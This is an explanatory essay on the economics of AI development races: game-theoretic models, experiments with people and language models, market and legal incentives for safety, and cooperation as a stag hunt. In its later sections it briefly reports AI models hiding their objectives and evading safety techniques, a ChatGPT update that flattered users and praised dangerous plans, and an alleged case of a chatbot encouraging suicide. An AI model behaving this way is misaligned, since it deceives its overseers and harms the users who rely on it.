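In one of their worked examples, enmity is 0.3, and one state starts at level 2 while the other starts at level 1. Each state has a 25% chance of rising one level per period, and the safer version has a 5% risk of disaster. Their rules give the following results for different levels of danger in the most powerful version.

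| Danger of the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the safer version | about 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the safer version at once; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful one | about 9% |
| 15% | Both always deploy the most powerful version they have | about 16% |

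Research that cut the danger from 22% to 15% would therefore roughly quadruple the chance of disaster. The states' behaviour changes when the danger falls to about 20%, and again at about 17%. Below 17%, the states are already as reckless as they can be, so further cuts in the danger reduce the chance of disaster. But even if the danger fell to just above 5%, the chance of disaster would also be just above 5%, which is still higher than at the start.

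Safety research is most likely to backfire when rivals are still holding back from using the most dangerous version of a technology. Bitter enemies may already be using it, in which case making it safer helps. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes do more good by improving a less powerful version, so that states have more reason to choose it.

The jumps are abrupt partly because the model has so few levels. Stafford and colleagues also assume that when several equilibria are possible, the rivals settle on the least dangerous one. If real rivals would have raced anyway, a safety improvement would have less caution to undo. The model gives a good reason to ask how developers will respond to a safety advance, but it does not show that such advances usually make things worse.

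This model also changes what to expect from a close race. Under public information in the 2013 model, the leader is most reckless when the runner-up is just behind. Here, a laggard may be more dangerous before it catches up. If enmity is high and its inferior technology has a fair chance of winning, it may deploy that technology immediately despite the risk. Once it draws level, it can deploy something equally powerful that it understands better. If enmity is low or its technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up.

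Helping a laggard might therefore make it more careful. *The IAEA Solution* models such a bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for leading are high, whether the bargain can hold depends on how far ahead the leader is.

### When it is dangerous to know a rival's strength

Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of the 2013 model but added luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level and k′ is its rival's, the state wins with probability

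e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mk′)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718… and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50.

They then calculated the risk for two bitter rivals, with enmity at 0.9 and the maximum capability, μ, at 1.44. When m is below 6, the race is safer if the rivals know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Above 6, public information makes the race more dangerous, as the 2013 paper warned. With no luck at all, the risk under the 2013 formulas is about 49% in both conditions.

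Luck has the most effect on rivals who know that they are close in capability. As its role in the race grows, each rival gains less from a small cut in safety, and both quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states, which respond much less to a change in the role of luck.

The practical question is then how decisive a small lead in AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as a technology matures, and give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American government could forecast how long the work would take, and it then increased funding drastically. This fits their account, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would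 have raised enmity whatever the physicists knew.

They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions also matter, each state gets less of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. In the simplest case (full enmity, μ = 1, no luck and no information about capabilities), the risk rises from 50% to 75% when the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's.

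Secrecy looks worse in models where rivals can slow down together. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose their speed while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. When the firms are level, both pause if they are not too far above the threshold, but race if they are well above it. Even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, there can still be an equilibrium in which both keep racing.

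*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes two related findings. Fudenberg and Koh, who also study two firms and a rising safety threshold, found that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace together. Firms that slow down together each need to see what the other is doing, so this finding conflicts with the 2013 advice to keep capabilities secret. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

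These newer models also simplify safety research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of two rivals who learn about safety at the same rate, both assume that developers can't change the speed of safety progress. Neither can show what happens when a company moves its researchers from safety work to speeding up development, which is one of the most obvious ways to cut corners.

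### People and chatbots in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a version of the imitation model's race in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

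The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers kept what they had earned during the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the game with language models, gives the prize as 100 points.

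Fernández Domingos and Han had announced in advance that they would compare the 60% and 90% groups, expecting safer play at the higher risk, but they found no significant difference. Players often chose Unsafe even at 90%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

The rules give each player some reason to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. But if both players choose Unsafe in every round, each can expect only about 7.

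The rival's previous choice mattered more. In analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were 80–90% higher if the rival had just chosen it, other factors being equal. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later. Both patterns fit the conditional strategies in the imitation models better than the single, permanent choice in the 2013 model.

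The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to take risks. After both players had chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, but every player faced the same competition, so the experiment could not show how reducing it would affect behaviour. The experiment also could not test how people act when a catastrophe would harm both players, because a setback hurt only the winner.

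Pham and colleagues tested seven language models in races of two to five players. They first checked whether the models understood the game. A model could recite the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. Describing the same game differently could also change a model's choices. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily as the number of players grew, and the pattern differed between models. Because the models were such unreliable players, the results neither support nor undermine the theorems about the number of racers.

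### The models side by side

The five models that this table compares give different advice partly because they describe different races.

| Model | Number of racers | Closeness | Information | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, imitation | More racers widen the dilemma zone | All start level | No comparison of public and private information | Useful in the dilemma zone; can lower developers' payoffs elsewhere |
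| Han and colleagues, promises | Two at a time | All start level | Partners notice every breach | Work best when they apply only to broken promises |
| Naudé and Dimitri | Only the strongest team enters, unless it seeks profit | Equally strong teams may both enter | No comparison | A tax on dangerous AI reduces investment |
| Stafford and colleagues | Main results also hold for three or more | A close race is safer if enmity is high and the laggard is capable | Rivals know each other's level | None |
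| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two | Rivals who know they are close take the fewest precautions | Public is safer than private, unless small leads are decisive | None |

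## Whether markets reward a developer for safety

In most of these models, a developer that takes precautions gives up speed or money and gets nothing from its customers in return. Ordinary companies, however, often do get paid for safety. When OpenAI announced *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* on 10 July 2019, it pointed out that few people would pay much for a car without working brakes. The first half of the paper, by Askell and colleagues, examines what normally makes companies produce safe goods and whether it will work for AI. The second half, on how rivals might come to trust each other, depends on the answer, because rivals have little left to agree on if customers, courts and regulators already reward enough safety work.

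They call the development of an AI system *responsible* if most people would tolerate its risks and would also accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. An untested system that happens to be harmless therefore doesn't qualify. Meeting this standard costs money, because a company has to collect better data, run more tests, study the system's likely effects on society and sometimes delay or abandon it. Some of the costs continue after development. A self-driving car with a low speed limit is safer but less useful, and a company that refuses to build a facial recognition system because it threatens civil liberties gives up all the revenue it would have earned.

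### What normally pays for safety

A company can recover what it spends on safety by avoiding the losses that a dangerous product would bring. Buyers who know that a product is dangerous will avoid it or pay less for it, and they may distrust the company's next product too. People injured by the product can sue. Regulators can fine the company or keep the product off the market. Economists expect that in an idealised market where everyone knows how much harm a product is likely to do, companies will spend about as much on safety as is best for society.

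Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies care only about profit, although they do not believe this. Employees and investors also care whether a product hurts people, and because such motives nearly always favour caution, the assumption describes a kind of worst case. Askell and colleagues also warn that the assumption can be self-fulfilling, because people who expect companies to pursue only profit may help to make them do so.

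### Why the same incentives may be weaker for AI

Buyers can rarely judge how safe an AI system is. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model is in much the same position as an airline passenger, who cannot inspect the flight software. Buyers could wait to see which systems fail, but those failures would harm someone, and some may be irreversible.

The developer may not know much more than its customers about how safe its product is. Neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, are hard to interpret, and nobody can test every possible input. An overconfident company will spend too little on safety even if its customers would pay for more. Regulators have the same difficulty, so they may be too strict or too lenient. OpenAI gives the imaginary example of a drone company whose software meets the official limit on failures. The software also explains its decisions, but the company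 knows that these explanations are misleading and meant mainly to reassure. The regulators lack the expertise to notice, and they and the public find out only when there is a catastrophe.

Often the person harmed is not the buyer. Courts in some American states buy software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. If the software is biased, it harms defendants, who did not choose it and cannot switch to another product. Other harms are so diffuse that no one can trace them to a company. For example, if people stop trusting what they read online because so much of it is machine-made, it is hard to say which developer should pay.

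Liability law also has an upper limit, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a trillion dollars of damage. Society should be willing to spend up to $1 billion to remove that risk. But the company can lose only $10 billion, so a purely financial calculation would justify spending no more than $10 million, a hundredth as much. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*. The problem is worst for the rarest and largest disasters, the kind that most worried the early writers on AI races.

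Regulation could fill some of these gaps, but Askell and colleagues expected it to be hard to write. Bad rules can discourage useful work or even add to the danger. AI companies can also move abroad fairly easily, so countries may compete to attract them with looser rules.

Askell and colleagues' last reason is that customers, courts and regulators mostly respond after something has gone wrong, which may be too late when progress is fast. If a company suddenly gained the equivalent of ten years' progress in, say, software for attacking computer networks, it could profit from that lead long before any lawsuit ended. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no working court to hear the case. They conclude that, if such leaps happen, checks before release would do more good than penalties afterwards. They describe sudden leaps as a hypothesis, and add that very fast but steady progress could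 cause the same trouble.

Most of these reasons also apply to other industries, though to a different degree. Few patients can judge the safety of a medicine, and a chemical plant can do more damage than its owner could pay for. A company's incentive to invest in safety depends on whether some institution makes up for the buyer's ignorance and the company's limited funds.

### Why drug makers do not race to the bottom

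A company will spend extra money wherever it brings the best return. When a rival is close behind, each week saved is worth more, so safety work has to bring a higher return to be funded. In the worst case Askell and colleagues describe, companies cut safety work so much that even the winner barely gains from winning. The winner might even think its own system is worse than no system, and release it only because a rival's release would be worse still.

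This argument seems too broad, because drug makers also gain a great deal from reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that older industries have to pay for more of the harm they cause. Regulation, industry standards, lawsuits and customers together raise the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept. A drug maker that skipped clinical trials could not legally sell its product, even if it finished first. Drug companies still race, but they have to meet enforced minimum standards, which the 2013 model left out.

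They offer this explanation as plausible and do not test it. In a footnote, they allow that something else might make such races unattractive, and that it might do the same in AI. For example, seeking a big lead may not be the best strategy. They had already conceded that latecomers often do better than pioneers and that an AI race may have no finish. Research on races with no finish suggests that one company tends to become dominant, and a leader that is far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

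### The case that safety sells

Brundage suggested earlier that customers may prefer careful companies, and Rinehart that commercial pressure leads companies to pay for better checks on models. Both suggestions imply that AI may need less outside help than the drug industry. The best early evidence for them comes from OpenAI's own products. In 2022, the company's researchers trained a language model on people's ratings of its answers, a method that safety researchers had helped to develop. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For them, training the model to do what people want improved its answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did. The smaller model also followed instructions better and invented fewer facts.

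Reputation can add to this effect. A business that pays monthly for an AI service can cancel after a bad failure, so a developer that wants years of revenue has a reason to prevent such failures. This incentive may be strongest for a company that advertises its caution. Askell and colleagues cite Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild, who studied American car recalls and found that the market punished highly regarded manufacturers more than others.

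These incentives all depend on what the customer notices and cares about. A bank will pay for a model that does not invent account balances. It has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger design a virus, because the bank bears only a tiny share of the risk. The optimistic argument is therefore most convincing for failures that hurt the customer, and hardly applies to harm to outsiders.

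### Aviation, where almost everyone is careful

Optimists often cite aviation, and OpenAI did too, observing that airlines as a whole benefit commercially because governments are vigilant about safety and investigate every incident in detail. Airlines also have an unusually direct reason to care about safety, because an accident in flight endangers their own aircraft along with their customers.

*The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Hunt, 2020), a white paper for a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley, drew on interviews to examine how the aviation industry was adopting AI. According to the summary reprinted in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), companies were using AI to predict when parts would need maintenance, plan routes and support human decisions, but were not handing over full control of the flight. Hunt did not conclude that competition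 was pushing companies to cut corners, although airlines' heavy use of automation might have made this easier to see in aviation.

Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, presents this measured approach as a possible model for other industries. Companies and regulators can work out a procedure on systems where a mistake would do little harm, and later use it for systems that could crash an aircraft. Hunt's study is also relevant to cooperation, since agreements on safety standards need to be reciprocal.

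The study shows that strong competition and slow adoption can coexist, but it cannot easily show which incentive made airlines cautious. They might be cautious because a crash could ruin them, or because regulators would never approve an opaque program as a pilot, and interviews are a poor way to separate the two. Hunt also lists differences that make the lesson harder to transfer, including the opacity of machine-learning models and the much faster pace at which developers replace them. A language model may be obsolete within a year, whereas an aircraft design may stay in service for decades.

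Aviation's safety record also took a long time to build. UND's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) puts a passenger's risk of dying on an American airliner at less than 1 in 98 million. It attributes this to more than a century of hard lessons and to a system in which anyone who works in aviation can report a problem anonymously and without punishment. Analysts then search the combined reports for signs of the next accident. The system depends on competitors sharing bad news and on technology changing slowly enough for the lessons to remain useful.

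Even so, the system failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing developed it under pressure from a new Airbus model, and wanted airlines to be able to fly it without expensive simulator training for their pilots. It added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and left that software out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The airlines were expert customers but had not spotted the danger, and the American regulator had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, most of them for well over a year. This cost Boeing many billions of dollars, but the prospect of such a loss had not been enough to prevent the crashes.

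### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless taxis allow a more direct comparison, because two companies, Cruise and Waymo, were selling nearly the same service in the same city. In August 2023, California's utilities commission allowed both to charge for rides in San Francisco at any hour. Cruise belonged mostly to General Motors (GM), and Waymo to Google's parent company, Alphabet. GM had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030.

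On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented information about them. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play regulators the full video over a poor internet connection, but had not told them about the dragging.

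Within two days, Cruise stopped driverless service across the country. In November, it recalled 950 cars and its chief executive resigned, and in December it dismissed about 900 people, roughly a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Waymo kept operating, and was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and more than 250,000 by April 2025.

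The injured woman was a pedestrian, not a customer, but her injury still helped to destroy the company's business. Customers had little to do with this. The official penalties were not large either. Cruise paid $1.5 million to the federal road-safety agency, $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report and $112,500 to the state commission, about $2.1 million in all. Losing its permits stopped the company from earning money in its most important city. Most of the financial incentive for safety therefore came from a regulator that could shut down the service.

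The contrast with Waymo fits the view that markets reward careful developers, but two companies are a small sample. Waymo had started earlier and had a richer owner. GM attributed its decision to the time and money that expansion would take and to growing competition, and did not cite the accident. Honesty may also have mattered as much as safe driving. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other as it was being towed through Phoenix. Waymo recalled its software and kept its permits. The collisions injured nobody, however, so regulators had less reason to act.

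Taxi companies need permission to use the road, whereas developers of language models had no comparable permit to lose in those years. A crash is also far easier to trace than much of the harm people fear from language models would be, because it has a time, a place, a victim and usually a video.

### What users and courts punished in 2025

Users can react quickly to a failure they see for themselves. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. Users posted examples of it praising absurd or dangerous plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. However, according to OpenAI's account of the mistake, some of its expert testers had felt before the release that something was slightly off, but the company went ahead because users in a trial seemed to like the new version. The market signal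 from users therefore favoured the worse model until the examples became embarrassing.

Lawsuits followed over more serious harm. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him, and that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week to release the model one day before a Google event. The alleged rush is almost exactly what Askell and colleagues had feared. OpenAI denied responsibility for the death, and introduced parental controls a month after the suit. Because Raine was a user, his parents could point to a product, a company and a record of his conversations.

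People who are not customers can also make a developer pay if the law gives them a clear claim. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The dispute was about copyright, not safety, but the claim was clear because each of about 500,000 works had an identifiable owner and American copyright law sets minimum damages for each work. A person who falls ill in an epidemic, or loses money to a fraud written with an AI system, would have much more trouble proving who was responsible.

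Insurance could in principle give developers an early incentive to be safe, because an insurer that charged careless developers more would make them pay for a risk before it caused harm. But in November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. They feared that one fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. Such exclusions leave a business that uses AI to bear its own losses, which may make it choose its supplier more carefully. But they also remove the insurer as an expert who could inspect the system and price its risks.

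Customers' stated concerns fit this pattern. The analyst firm Futurum Group surveyed 820 decision-makers in the first half of 2026, according to its *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase*. Reliability and the control of *hallucinations*, a model's confident false statements, were a leading obstacle to adopting AI for 55% of organisations, and privacy and security were one for 53%. These problems mainly endanger the organisation that buys the system. A developer that reduces them can expect more sales, but the figures are not evidence that buyers would pay for protection against a catastrophe elsewhere.

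### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the document that an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. It is useful evidence because the company had to describe both what it hopes to earn and what could go wrong. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so companies tend to list even unlikely risks. A warning therefore does not show that Anthropic thinks the event is likely.

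Anthropic delayed training a new model by more than a month to improve its defences against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. It also warned that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Criminals could harm outsiders by running a stolen model without safeguards, but Anthropic would also lose exclusive control of one of its most valuable possessions. The delay is therefore an imperfect example of sacrificing profit for safety, since some of the expense would make sense for a company that cared only about profit.

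Anthropic's dispute with the American government is a clearer case. The company refused to allow the military every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass surveillance at home and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that other customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Its limits mostly protect people who are not its customers, and the customer in this case wanted fewer limits and punished the company for keeping them.

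Dario Amodei gave more examples in a public reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). One was a set of strong filters meant to stop people from using Anthropic's models to make biological weapons. Amodei described these and other choices as very costly to the company. This is plausible for the filters, since they give legitimate customers almost no benefit and sometimes block innocent questions. Calvin had listed counterexamples, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's choices had a substantial cost, but thinks that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

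Amodei also believes that Anthropic can succeed commercially while competing on safety, and that visible good practice will lead its rivals to follow. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that the company's faith in its own good intentions gives it licence to pursue its commercial interests aggressively. Both views could be right, but neither is evidence of how many customers chose Anthropic because of its caution. The company's growth isn't clear evidence either, because its models were also among the best available. Customers seem to have judged Anthropic by its product. When growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), mostly blamed models that users disliked, complaints about data retention and a strong new model from OpenAI.

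Parts of the filing resemble the 2019 paper's list of weak incentives. Askell and colleagues had worried that a developer might not know how safe its own system was. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their behaviour might decline. Askell and colleagues also warned that some harms could be too large for any company or insurer to cover. Nolan reports that Anthropic acknowledged a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of the entire insurance industry. Such a loss would fall mainly on people who had never bought Anthropic's products or shares.

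Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company told everyone else little about the risks to them. That is to be expected of a document written for prospective shareholders. Investors lose money from harm to outsiders only if a court, a regulator or an angry public makes the company pay for it. This gap between the risks to investors and the risks to everyone else also weakens the company's financial incentive to be safe. The filing did not put investors off. The shares were priced at $83 and opened 34% higher on 19 November.

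Anthropic's legal form is meant to help with this. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The company had taken in $33.2 billion over nine months and committed to spending $900.9 billion on infrastructure. By Mowshowitz's account, it also had about $131 billion on hand, so it could afford a short pause, but a long one would leave it with bills that it needs continued sales to pay.

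## Cooperation as a stag hunt: what would let rivals trust each other

A company could pause for longer if its competitors paused too, because it would lose fewer customers. In the second half of their 2019 paper, Askell and colleagues ask when a company can count on its competitors to show the same restraint. They reduce the problem to two companies, each of which either cooperates, by developing AI responsibly, or defects. A company's payoff depends on both choices.

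| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | a | b |
| Company defects | c | d |

The company gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect.

### The trust threshold

Let p be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that its rival will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth pa + (1 − p)b on average, and defecting is worth pc + (1 − p)d. The company does better by cooperating if

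p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b).

Here a − c is what the company gains by being careful when its rival is careful too, and d − b is what it loses by being careful when its rival is not. If both are positive, the company should cooperate whenever p is above

p* = (d − b) / ((d − b) + (a − c)).

This is the *trust threshold*, the lowest probability of the rival cooperating at which it pays to cooperate. Askell and colleagues give the inequality and leave the last step to the reader. (One of their footnotes swaps b and c when it lists how each payoff affects the incentive to cooperate, but the inequality has them the right way round.)

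Suppose a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2. Compared with defecting, being careful earns a company 1 more if its rival is careful and 2 less if its rival is careless, so p* is 2/3. A company that thinks its rival is only 60% likely to be careful will therefore defect. If the rival has the same doubts, both end up with 2 instead of the 4 they would have got by cooperating, even though neither wanted to cheat the other.

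Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, or assurance game, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any one can leave to catch a hare. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both companies cooperate and one in which both defect. Mutual cooperation gives both a higher payoff, but defection is safer because it guarantees a payoff of at least 2.

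If c were 5 instead of 3, the company would do better by defecting even against a rival that was certain to cooperate. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and no level of trust would make cooperating the better choice.

Trust is harder to establish among more competitors. Suppose that cooperation pays off for a lab only if all four of its rivals cooperate, and that the rivals decide independently. For there to be a 2/3 chance that all four cooperate, each must be about 90% likely to do so. With nine rivals, each must be about 96% likely to cooperate. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. If the four rivals always acted alike, each would need only a 2/3 chance of cooperating.

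### Five factors

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and each of the other four changes one payoff.

| Factor | Change in the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | A rival has kept earlier agreements |
| Shared upside | a rises | Customers pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | b rises | A careful company keeps its customers while a rival rushes ahead |
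| Low advantage | c falls | A court makes a careless company pay for the harm it causes |
| Shared downside | d falls | Carelessness by everyone brings a public backlash against the industry |

In the example, changing any one payoff by 1 in the right direction lowers the trust threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. Raising a to 5 or lowering c to 2 doubles the gain from being careful alongside a careful rival. Raising b to 1 or lowering d to 1 halves the loss from being careful alone. With any of these changes, the company that was 60% confident would choose to be careful.

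When c is 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither greater trust nor lower exposure gives the company a reason to cooperate with a careful rival. Only raising a or lowering c can do that. For example, a fine of 2 for every careless release would reduce c from 5 to 3 and d from 2 to 0, so cooperating would never be the worse choice.

Trust and payoffs also affect each other. A company that learns that its rival has less to gain from defecting has more reason to trust it, and the rival can then trust the company more in return. Distrust can spread in the same way. Askell and colleagues expect more distrust in a close race, because each company knows that the other has more to gain by defecting.

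A mistake by one company can also lead both to defect. Suppose that one company underestimates the danger of its technology and so believes that c is 5, while its rival correctly believes that c is 3. The mistaken company defects. If the rival knows what the other company believes, it defects too, although it would have cooperated with a better-informed competitor.

### Which game the companies are playing

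The case for building trust depends on the game. With a = 4 and b = 0, different values of c and d produce four different games.

| c | d | Game | When cooperating pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Stag hunt | If p is above 2/3 |
| 5 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma | Never |
| 5 | −5 | Chicken | If p is below 5/6 |
| 3 | −5 | Prisoner's delight | Always |

*Chicken* is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. AI development would have this structure if carelessness by both companies led to a disaster worse than losing the race. A company would then be careful if it expected its rival to be reckless, and would be tempted to take risks if it trusted its rival to be careful. Askell and colleagues acknowledge in their footnotes that greater trust reduces cooperation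 in such games.

The table describes a single decision, whereas AI companies release new models year after year. Askell and colleagues think this makes cooperation more likely, because a company that defects can expect its rivals to retaliate later. They note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma may have payoffs more like those of a stag hunt.

For example, suppose companies repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma in which c is 5 and d is 2, and each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so the contest lasts ten rounds on average. A company can always defect, or it can cooperate until its rival defects and then defect from the next round on. Two conditional cooperators each get 4 per round, or 40 in total, while two constant defectors each get 20 in total. If a conditional cooperator meets a constant defector, the defector gets 5 in the first round and 2 in each later one, for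 a total of 23. The cooperator gets nothing in the first round and 2 in each later one, for a total of 18. These totals make the repeated game a stag hunt with a trust threshold of only about 11%.

The advantage of repetition disappears if the race is likely to end soon. When the chance of another round is below one third, the immediate gain from defecting outweighs the loss from any later retaliation, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Askell and colleagues accept that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a single round. Companies might therefore cooperate for years and then defect when they believe a decisive system is within reach.

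Public statements by AI developers do not show whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) used the more pessimistic label. That month, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. But in either game, companies prefer restraint by everyone to restraint by no one, so they would have reason to call for a general slowdown.

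Early writers on AI mostly assumed the payoffs instead of measuring them. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, reviewed this literature and found it generally poorly grounded in the wider social science of collective action. Social scientists had studied many groups that solved such problems themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, for example, found that lasting agreements over fisheries and irrigation usually had clear membership, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small. Her cases involved neighbours who expected to deal with each other for decades, and AI companies may not expect that.

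In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) modeled cooperation in larger groups. They simulated a population of 100 AI researchers, divided into groups of up to 20, who could follow an ethical guideline or ignore it. Those who followed it gave up a fraction of their resources. If too few members of a group followed it, everyone in the group risked a loss. Researchers tended to copy others who had done better.

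When the burden of compliance was large compared with the expected loss, the result was a prisoner's dilemma, and almost everyone ignored the guideline. In rare conditions, everyone had reason to follow it, a situation LaCroix and Mohseni call a "prisoner's delight". Between these extremes, two outcomes were stable, one in which almost nobody followed the guideline and one in which some researchers followed it while others took advantage of them. As in a stag hunt, cooperation was hard to start because one person's compliance achieves nothing if the group needs two people to comply.

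Small groups did better because each member's choice mattered more. If at least half of a group must comply, and each member other than one researcher has a 50% chance of complying, that researcher's choice decides the outcome 38% of the time in a group of four but only 18% of the time in a group of 20. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend voluntary agreements within small groups, with only a few demands that are easy to meet, and doubt that a universal code would work as well.

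This advice is hard to apply to catastrophic risks. In the model, a group that cooperates protects itself whatever other groups do, but three careful AI companies would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a fourth. Defectors in the model save only the cost of compliance, whereas a careless AI company might also take its rivals' customers. A small agreement could still help its members build trust, but it would protect them only if it eventually included every developer able to cause a catastrophe.

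LaCroix and Mohseni also suggest that overstating the consequences of failed cooperation may be less harmful than understating them, because an unnecessary precaution does less damage than a missing one. However, a company that catches a competitor exaggerating a danger has less reason to believe that competitor's next warning.

### Four strategies from 2019

Askell and colleagues recommend promoting accurate beliefs. Some people may wrongly think safety risks are negligible or that companies' interests conflict more than they do. Others may care too much about beating a rival and too little about what both could gain. Companies also need to know that their concerns are shared. If two companies privately fear the same accident, but each thinks the other is indifferent, neither has much reason to propose joint precautions. Askell and colleagues cite the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose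 signatories agreed to avoid an arms race, as an example of a remedy. Hostile language about competitors can have the opposite effect by leading companies to expect a ruthless race and prepare for one.

Companies can also work together on research problems, such as how to prove that an AI system will behave as intended or how to counter fake images and video. Such projects can produce methods that make precautions cheaper. They also show each company who is working on safety and let researchers from rival companies get to know each other.

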